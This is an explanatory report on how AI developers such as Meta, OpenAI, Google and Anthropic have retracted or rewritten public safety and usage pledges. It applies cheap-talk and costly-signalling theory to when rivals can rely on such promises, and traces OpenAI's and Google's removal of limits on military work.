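# How AI companies have withdrawn or rewritten public pledges, and what this tells rivals

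## What have AI companies promised, and what counts as taking it back?

In February 2025 Meta published a policy for its most capable AI models. If tests put a model at the "high" level of risk, meaning that it would significantly help someone towards a catastrophic outcome such as a biological attack, the rule was "Do not release". A second version, published in April 2026, changed the rule for that level to "Deploy with mitigations". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers revise such policies, sets out both texts. They differ less than the quoted rules suggest, because the old policy already required Meta to work on reducing the risk to moderate, and the new one requires strong evidence that safeguards will survive deliberate attack before Meta can release the model. Meta also listed the change in its change log. But the new policy conditionally allows releases that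 the old one prohibited, and Meta needed nobody's consent to make that change.

Most large AI developers have made public promises, for instance about how they test their models or which customers they will turn away. A *pledge* is a company's public promise to do or not do something, which no outside party can enforce. A *reversal* is any change that removes or loosens a pledge, whatever the company's reason, including that the pledge was foolish.

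### Four kinds of pledge

Pledges differ in who they are made to and who can change them. A company's principles about its own conduct are made to the general public, and the company can change them by editing a web page. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises on its transparency page to cover any rise in electricity prices that its data centers cause for consumers. Google's promise not to build AI for weapons, which it dropped in 2025, was the same kind of pledge.

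A usage policy is a company's set of rules for what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's prohibits, among other things, activities that involve terrorism, child exploitation or deception around elections. The company can close the account of a customer who breaks these rules, but nobody can enforce them against the company, which is free to rewrite them. The policy is still a pledge of sorts, because rules for customers also commit the company to limits on whom it will serve. When OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, it lifted a restriction on itself as well as on its customers.

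Safety frameworks are more elaborate pledges. Each is a developer's published policy on testing models for severe risks and on what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

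Most of these frameworks have an if-then structure. OpenAI, for example, describes a capability that would worry it, such as giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It then tests its models for that capability. A model that has it has reached the "High" threshold, and OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

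OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the test, decides what counts as sufficient, and can change all of these. It calls the text "a living document", and other developers reserve similar powers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, needs its board's approval and outside advice before it raises its thresholds, but none of these procedures gives an outsider a veto.

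Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. But the developer still writes the framework, so the state can enforce the current version but not the one it replaced. Anthropic now keeps two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements and the RSP as its voluntary policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks had become fuller but had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

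Joint pledges are those that several companies make together to governments. The official fact sheet for the first, archived by the policy archive AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists seven companies that came to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their eight commitments included having insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behavior, known as red-teaming, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House called the pledges a "bridge to government action".

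The detailed terms favored the companies. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. Read strictly, these commitments don't cover a new model that only matches its rivals. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

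At the federal level, earlier promises have led mostly to more promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed further voluntary commitments with President Trump (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball (2026) describes a four-point plan for independent audits and internal controls, and takes it to mean that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

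AI companies made their most demanding joint pledge at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed it, including Zhipu from China, Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. The central promise, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is that "in the extreme" a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

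No single signatory can edit the Seoul text, but each company uses its own framework to set the thresholds that the text refers to. The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided they give reasons in public. A company can therefore greatly weaken its Seoul pledge by changing its thresholds.

### Retraction and rewrite

A *retraction* is a reversal that deletes the pledge. Until February 2026, for example, Anthropic's RSP contained a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards than the baseline. Version 3.0 contains neither that promise nor a replacement. A *rewrite* keeps a pledge on the subject but makes it narrower, vaguer, conditional or optional. Zhu gives an example of each of the several forms a rewrite can take.

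| Form | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Meta, February 2025: the framework covers models that match or exceed the frontier | Meta, by late March 2025: it covers only models that exceed the frontier |
| "Will" becomes "may" | Google DeepMind, February 2025: the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" | September 2025: safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
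| A lost number | Google DeepMind, February 2025: AI progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | September 2025: accelerating "from historical rates" |
| A new condition | OpenAI, December 2023: no allowance for what rivals do | April 2025: OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| A move to another document | Anthropic, May 2025: plans in the RSP for security audits, with independent validation and expert red-teamers | By July 2026: a shorter statement in the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic has its security controls tested and reviewed |

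Zhu counts a change to a pledge as material only if it alters one of six things: scope, threshold or trigger, who acts, the strength of the obligation, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. "Must", "will" and the plain present tense are the strongest wording, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Moving to a weaker term counts as loosening the pledge even if nothing else changes, but rewording it at the same strength is not a material change. A material change that tightens a pledge is not a reversal.

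These judgments can be delicate. Google DeepMind arguably gave up nothing binding when it cut "2x", which was only ever an example. Two other changes are better reasons to call the revision a loosening. The earlier threshold used the fixed period 2020 to 2024 as its baseline, whereas the later one uses "historical rates", which could rise as faster years are included. The earlier threshold also covered a model that *can* accelerate AI development to that degree, while the later one covers only a model that somebody has already used to do it.

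The new condition in OpenAI's framework is a *competitor clause*, a provision that lets a developer lower its safeguards in response to rivals, or otherwise ties its restraint to what they do. OpenAI announced the clause openly. Since then, the strength of its promise has depended partly on how other companies act, even though they never made that promise.

A pledge that moves to another document may end up weaker or stronger. Anthropic's audit pledge lost most of its detail when it moved, but it is now in the document that Anthropic uses to comply with California's law, so the shorter version may well be more binding than the longer one. A pledge that moves to a list of recommendations becomes weaker, because recommendations bind nobody. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, in the same revision that dropped its promise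 to pause.

It can even be hard to tell a retraction from a rewrite. In 2023 OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models more deeply. That sentence is missing from the 2025 version. Zhu first recorded this as a removal, then on review changed it to a weakening, because the later text has a clause on outside evaluation. Under that clause, which METR reproduces, OpenAI will work with third parties if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Either label is defensible, but OpenAI no longer promises outsiders access.

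Neither label shows whether the company was wrong to make the change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that some developers had made their commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. But it acknowledges that a company may have learned that its first attempt was badly calibrated, or may have changed only what it discloses, not what it does. It adds that outsiders can hardly tell without a change log that gives reasons.

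### Reversal and breach

A company reverses a pledge when it changes the text, and breaches it when it leaves the text in place but doesn't follow it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. If the report was right, this was a breach, or at best a long delay, rather than a reversal, because the agreement had not changed. The Seoul pledge provides a clearer example of a breach, since its deadline for publishing a framework passed in February 2025 and METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had still not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu.

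Anyone with both versions of a document can show that a company reversed a promise. A breach is usually harder to prove, because much of the relevant conduct happens inside the company, and outsiders assessing compliance depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. A company that expects to miss a promise can also avoid a breach by rewriting the promise first. A record of compliance is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless one also knows how often the company has rewritten its promises.

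Some events don't count as taking back a pledge. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards under its competitor clause, it will be following its written policy, because the reversal came in April 2025, when it added the clause. If regulation arrives and the 2023 White House pledges lapse, they will have ended as planned. Anthropic's removal of those pledges from its website, which came to light in March 2025, is a stranger case. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honor them. By Clark's account the promise still stood, but no one could have known that from the website.

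### Why rivals and governments read these documents

A developer that holds back alone may fall behind. If it can trust its rivals to stop at the same threshold, it loses much less by stopping, so it has reason to care what they have promised and whether they will keep their promises. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this reason for dropping the company's promise to pause. Futurism quotes him doubting that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies more reason to loosen them further.

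Foreign governments have a similar interest but even less information, because states have promised one another so little. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) affirms leaders' dedication to "international cooperation and dialogue". A day later, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, which did not yet exist, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. No government promised to halt a project of its own, though the companies at the same summit did, at least in the extreme case. So an official in Beijing who wants to know when an American developer would stop has little to consult except that developer's own framework. An official in Washington with the same question about Chinese developers has even less, because Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax all signed the Seoul pledge but are on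 METR's list of signatories without a framework.

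## When is it safe for a rival to rely on a promise?

AI companies know that their competitors can rewrite their safety frameworks. That alone doesn't make the frameworks useless, because people often sensibly rely on promises that nobody could enforce. Economists and political scientists have worked out fairly exactly when this makes sense. It depends on how much one party would gain by breaking its promise and how much the other would lose before finding out.

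### When talk is cheap

*Cheap talk* is a message that the sender can send and later contradict without penalty. A company's promise to pause is cheap talk if nobody would penalize the company for dropping it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can be informative when the two sides have enough interests in common, though some economists dismiss them all. They test whether a statement of intent is *self-signaling*, meaning the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and whether it is *self-committing*, meaning the speaker, once believed, does best by carrying it out. Someone who tells a friend which restaurant she is going to passes both tests, because she wants his company and gains nothing by sending him elsewhere.

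Promises to hold back in a race do worse, and in a prisoner's dilemma they fail both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners each choose how hard to work on a joint project. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each partner therefore gets more by slacking, whatever the other does, and a promise to work hard doesn't change that.

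The stag hunt is a more hopeful case. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who hunts rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag, and 7 if both hunt rabbits. Here a promise to hunt stag is self-committing, since a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by doing the same. It still isn't self-signaling, because even a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would like the other to hunt stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the promise isn't credible. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that talking would help anyway. With the payoffs they use, the listener should hunt stag only if the promise is at least 87.5% likely to be kept.

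AI developers who would all prefer a slower race are in a similar position. Each might keep its promise if the others kept theirs, and each would also be happy to see its rivals slow down while it kept going.

A developer may also want to seem a bit more cautious than it is, but not so cautious that its customers leave. Farrell and Rabin summarize a 1982 model of this kind of incentive by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, which they illustrate with a worker who would like her employer to think her slightly more able than she is. If the employer marks down every claim by a fixed amount, she adds that amount back on, so the employer can't rely on precise claims but can sometimes rely on rough ones. If she can only claim to be "able" or "less able", overclaiming might land her in a job she can't do, and she may prefer to tell the truth. A rival could likewise reasonably believe a developer's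 general stance while ignoring the exact threshold at which it says it would stop.

### Making a promise costly to break

One remedy is a *costly signal*, an act or statement whose consequences would deter a party that did not mean it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) describes the paradox that power over an opponent "may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he just says that $16,000 is his limit, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him a total of over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, and he can prove this to the seller by showing him the contract.

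The bet fails as a commitment if the seller can pay the third party to cancel it. An AI company's pledge is weaker still, because the company can cancel it alone. Schelling defines a promise as a commitment to the other party, who alone can release the promiser, so by his definition the pledge is hardly a promise. He points out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. Without it, nobody would lend to them or sign contracts with them.

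When no court can enforce a promise, a company can still stake its reputation on it. Schelling notes that this requires publicity, since the audience has to know both what the company promised and what it then did. If a company can loosen a pledge without anyone noticing, its reputation won't suffer. The penalty also has to be large enough. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives an example in which a commitment works only if the player would lose more than 2 units by breaking it. With a smaller penalty, the opponent can see that the player would still back down.

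Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applies these ideas to governments. He distinguishes two ways leaders can make their statements costly. They can *tie their hands* by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard the pledge. Or they can *sink costs* by spending money up front, for instance to mobilize troops. Tying hands changes what a leader will want to do later, whereas a purely sunk cost shows only that the leader cared enough to pay it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

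Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. They count a public commitment to test models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. They also use two mechanisms that Quek developed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a verification program, fall due later whatever the sender does. The sender pays reducible costs up front but can recover some of the money, depending on what it does later. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

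A testing pledge may not bind a company, since that depends on somebody penalizing the company for dropping it. CSET warns that commercial actors may see such penalties differently from governments. A company answers to customers, staff and investors, some of whom may welcome the reversal. So the same kind of pledge could be credible from one company but not from another.

Spending money on safety may not show that a developer will keep its promise either. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs would reveal little about its intentions, because an aggressive state would be willing to pay them too. Such a state gains even more than a restrained one from reassuring its adversaries, since it can use the time to become dominant. A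 developer that hopes to overtake a trusting rival has a similar reason to spend money on appearing cautious.

Patell and Guest raise two further problems. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has raised the stakes, and the people who made a promise may leave or change their minds. Both problems apply to companies, though probably less severely. Patell and Guest are worried about a state so powerful that it no longer cares what other states think, whereas a company a few months ahead still needs customers and has to obey the law.

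### How sure does a rival need to be?

Few pledges by AI companies are fully credible, then, but a rival can still gain by relying on one that isn't. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argues that a company should develop AI responsibly if it can expect to do better that way than by cutting corners, given the chance that its competitor will also act responsibly. A company is more likely to develop AI responsibly if it trusts the competitor, would gain a lot from mutual restraint, and would lose little by being the only one to hold back.

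A simplified version of their condition gives a formula. Suppose that a rival gains *a* if both sides hold back, loses *L* if it holds back but the other side reverses its promise, and gets 0 if it races. Let *q* be the probability that the other side keeps its promise. On average, holding back is then worth

*qa* − (1 − *q*)*L*

and this is at least 0 when

*q* ≥ *L* / (*a* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the *reliance threshold*. The rival gains by restraining itself in return if the other side is at least this likely to keep its promise.

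The rival's loss depends largely on how long it takes to notice a reversal, because it can start racing again once it does. The table below assumes, for illustration, that *a* is 2 and that the rival loses 1 for each month before it notices.

| Months before the rival notices | Loss (*L*) | Reliance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.86 |

If the rival would need six months to notice a reversal, it should hold back only if the promise is at least 75% likely to be kept. If it would notice within a month, 33% is enough, so holding back can make sense even when the other side will probably break its promise. Other values of *a* and *L* would give other thresholds, but a shorter delay in noticing always lowers them. The rival may therefore still be able to rely on a reversible promise if it would see the reversal quickly.

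California's thirty-day deadline for publishing a changed framework comes close to the one-month case, but only if the company changes the text before it changes its behavior. If it secretly breaches a policy it has left in place, its rivals may not find out for a year. Rivals also need to be able to restart quickly. A rival that has canceled its chip orders and needs two months to recover will lose three months even if it notices within one, which raises its threshold to 0.60.

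Another way to limit the loss is to promise less at a time. Schelling gives the example of two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second will be tempted to cheat, and the fear of this may prevent any agreement. If they pay in small installments instead, neither risks much at any stage. Developers could similarly promise a month's restraint and renew it only if their rivals had held back too. Askell and colleagues also recommend that companies increase their openness gradually and in step with each other.

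### "We will if they will"

The formula sets the value of racing at 0 whatever the other side does. But a company that races while its competitor holds back may gain a valuable lead, and the fuller condition in Askell and colleagues' paper includes the value of that lead. If the lead is worth *c*, the reliance threshold becomes *L* / (*a* − *c* + *L*). In the one-month example, a lead worth 1 raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.50. If the lead is worth 3, which is more than the gain from mutual restraint, the rival does better to race even if the promise is perfectly reliable.

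A company can solve this problem with a conditional promise to hold back only for as long as its rival does. The rival then can't gain a lasting lead by racing, because the company will race too. Racing is again worth about 0 for the rival, and the threshold falls back to 0.33, even if a one-sided lead would have been worth 3. Schelling makes a similar point with two small games. In one, a player needs only reassurance, so an unconditional promise is enough. In the other, each player would rather exploit the other's restraint, so if they move in turn, the second player must promise to cooperate only if the first does.

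Conditional promises can also be easier to believe, because they never require a company to hold back while its competitors move ahead. An unconditional promise does require this, even though that is when holding back hurts the company most. Rivals can foresee this, so they have little reason to trust an unconditional promise.

Farrell and Rabin discuss a firm that tells its only competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Suppose both agree, on the understanding that they will go back to competing as soon as either cheats. If they care enough about future profits, each does best to keep the bargain while the other does. A firm that planned to cheat would make the same offer, to profit from the other's restraint for a while, so the offer doesn't prove good faith. Still, antitrust law discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence generally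 supports this policy.

A conditional promise works only if each side can see what the other is doing. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything, and according to Schelling this made the proposal implausible. He suggests basing bargains on something visible, even if it isn't quite what matters, as when a firm pays its sales staff for sales rather than effort. AI developers could more easily check whether a rival had released a model than whether it had slowed its research.

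The two sides also need to agree in advance on what would trigger the promise or end it. In 2018 OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Askell and colleagues cite this pledge as a response to worries about racing, but a competitor could not tell from the wording whether it would qualify. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a similar weakness. The company will delay development only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted in Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*, 2026), and nobody outside Anthropic can observe what it believes. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes an approach that comes closer to an agreed trigger, because a developer writes its trigger down in advance. In existing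 frameworks, though, the trigger is usually what the developer's own model can do.

Even a well-designed conditional promise can collapse by mistake. If one company wrongly concludes that the other has started racing, it will race too, and the other will respond in kind. Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness, which can stop a single misreading from destroying trust. But a company that waits to be sure loses more if the other has in fact gone back on its promise.

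### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a single decision, but developers face one another repeatedly. Askell and colleagues therefore think one-shot models are too pessimistic, because companies that expect to meet again can build trust and retaliate against cheats. They add that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-shot game. Early leads might also compound. If each month of delay added twice the loss of the month before, the rival's total loss from a six-month delay would be 63 instead of 6, and the threshold would be 0.97 instead of 0.75. The threshold for a one-month delay would still be 0.33.

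There are also more than two developers. Suppose a company will gain from holding back only if three competitors all keep their promises, and it needs to be 75% sure they will. If their decisions are independent, each promise must be about 91% likely to hold. The decisions probably aren't independent, though, since one company's reversal gives the others a reason to follow.

No one knows the real payoffs either. A government that thinks an unrestrained race could end in catastrophe will value racing at less than 0. If it sets the value at −1 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold for a six-month delay falls from 0.75 to about 0.63. So two governments could agree on how trustworthy a company is and still disagree about whether to rely on it. They would also have to estimate *q*, and their best evidence for that is how AI companies have treated their earlier promises.

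## How did OpenAI and Google drop their limits on military work?

In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on using its models for "military and warfare", and in February 2025 Google deleted a promise not to build AI for weapons. By the end of April 2026 both companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on its classified networks for any lawful purpose.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

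Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", such as "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept, which revealed the change in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, wrote that the rule seemed to exclude the Pentagon and every other military as customers. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, similarly called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", according to NBC San Diego.

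The ban could also be read more narrowly, because the policy listed military use as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. On that reading, an army clerk who asked ChatGPT to tidy up a purchase order may not have broken it. The Intercept found signs that American military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. OpenAI did little to clarify which reading was right, and in 2023 it wouldn't tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

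OpenAI was also working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on the AI Cyber Challenge, a project on the security of open-source software that DARPA had announced in 2023. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI rewrote its rules so that its Pentagon work could go ahead, amid confusion over whether its projects violated them. If that is right, OpenAI changed its pledge partly to fit work it was already doing.

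OpenAI's new policy removed the ban on military use but kept the ban on weapons. It told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The weapons ban was, if anything, slightly more explicit than before, since the old example mentioned only developing them. But the new policy did not address other work that armed forces do, such as moving supplies, writing software and sifting intelligence.

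OpenAI did not mention the deletion in its own account of the update. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), the company wrote a single line for January 10, 2024, explaining that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". A notice quoted in The Independent calls them "more readable". The deletion was therefore a *silent revision*, which means that a company materially changes a commitment without identifying the change in its own account of the revision, whatever its motive.

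The deletion was also easy to miss because OpenAI had reorganized the whole page at the same time. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to the terms of online services, published a volunteer's summary of the new version, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024). The summary described the new universal rules as the existing restrictions, rephrased and with added examples. It covers details as small as profanity in the names of custom chatbots but doesn't mention the military. The Intercept reported the deletion on January 12, two days after the change.

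### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI expanded its explanation over the following days. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that "Don't harm others" was "broad yet easily grasped". He declined to say whether this principle ruled out all military use. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, and that the update would provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

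On January 16 Makanju gave an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reports that she said OpenAI had also held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. According to Semafor, she said the company would keep its ban on developing weapons.

This is a good reason to change the rule. A policy is badly drafted if it makes a company turn away work on veterans' suicide because of who is asking, and Makanju said that many people had understood the ban that way. But it is a weaker reason for the change OpenAI actually made. The company could have listed the military uses it would accept and told people that it was removing the ban. The edit also did not make the policy clearer about military use. Someone wondering whether an army could use ChatGPT to plan an offensive would have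 found the answer in the old policy but might have had to guess from the new one.

Two outside experts also told The Intercept where the new wording might lead, and later events have proved both largely right. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the wording emphasized legality over safety, and pointed out that much of warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, suggested that a rule about weapons would leave OpenAI free to support the systems around them, including command and control.

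### OpenAI's Pentagon contracts

OpenAI's first steps toward military work were modest. Fortune (2024) reported that by October 2024 OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps the government buy from private companies, in the hope of winning Pentagon work. That month, OpenAI (2024) promised to formally review every potential national security project. It gave mild examples of what it might do, such as translation, logistics and research on reducing civilian harm.

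The contracts that followed went further. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting", which OpenAI's old policy would have excluded on almost any reading.

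On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The company published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", subject to three limits that OpenAI calls red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

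OpenAI's contract is looser than its stated red line on autonomous weapons. In its summary of the red line, OpenAI says its technology will not direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause it published bars the models from doing so independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

OpenAI has several answers to this worry. It says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the government can't widen its permission by relaxing them later. The company also provides its models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. It keeps control of its safety systems and has staff with security clearances involved. These are real safeguards if they work as OpenAI describes, and the company can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. But outsiders have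 to take much of this on trust. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal.

After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause on March 2 that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. Public pressure could still tighten the terms, then, but it did not bring back anything like the old ban. The amended contract that Biddle obtained allows the company to send its engineers to "warfighting support settings", including the military's combatant commands. The government redacted the contract's entire section on "System Oversight".

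OpenAI and The Intercept also disagree about the status of a document that describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as having "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would rarely turn down a request. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted that, and the Pentagon eventually supported OpenAI's account. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, notes that it had asked only for final contracts and that none of the documents is labeled a draft. On balance, the document is better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what OpenAI gave it. The signed February 27 version has a section under the same heading,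 but the government redacted its text.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) set out the company's position more fully. The company said that it wanted to be open about how governments can and can't use its technology, and that the red lines in its Pentagon contract were consistent with its new principles. Those principles do not categorically exclude offensive military operations or work on targeting, though systems that automate substantial parts of targeting require "heightened scrutiny". Humans must exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, but instead of approving each action a system takes, they can decide in advance what type of target it may engage, where and for how long.

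The weapons ban that OpenAI kept in 2024 is still in its usage policy, but it no longer applies to everyone. The version in force since November 20, 2026 prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons", but allows OpenAI to grant "case-by-case exceptions" to particular partners, with national security as the example. An ordinary customer therefore faces a stricter written rule than in January 2024, while a government can ask for an exception. This time OpenAI announced the change to its national security rules, in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

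### Google's list of things it would not build

Google's promise came out of staff protests over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the protesters wrote. Google decided not to renew the contract, and a few days later, on June 7, Pichai published seven principles for the company's AI work.

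Below the principles, Google listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies with a purpose that goes against human rights or widely accepted principles of international law

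Google's list ruled out less than people often remember. Google could still proceed with risky technologies if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and it didn't specify which norms applied to surveillance. It also said it would keep working with governments and the military in many areas, including cybersecurity, recruitment and veterans' healthcare. OpenAI later cited two of these, cybersecurity and the welfare of veterans, among its reasons for deleting its own ban. Google's text shows that a company could allow such work and still limit other military work.

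The list might not even have excluded Project Maven. Software that picks out objects in drone footage doesn't injure anyone, but an officer may use its results to choose a target. Whether that "directly" facilitates injury depends on how one reads the word. But Google stated explicitly in the post that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons".

Google called the principles "concrete standards" and said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted at the time that Pichai had not specified how anyone would hold the company to them.

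### How the list disappeared

*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, Washington Post, 2025) reports that Google's list was still online on January 30, 2025, according to a copy in the Internet Archive. It was gone by February 4.

That day Google published *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. Most of it is about things other than the company's AI principles, including its annual report on responsible AI and a new version of its safety framework. Towards the end, it says that Google is updating the principles to focus on "three core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It doesn't mention that the old principles listed applications to avoid, or that the new ones don't.

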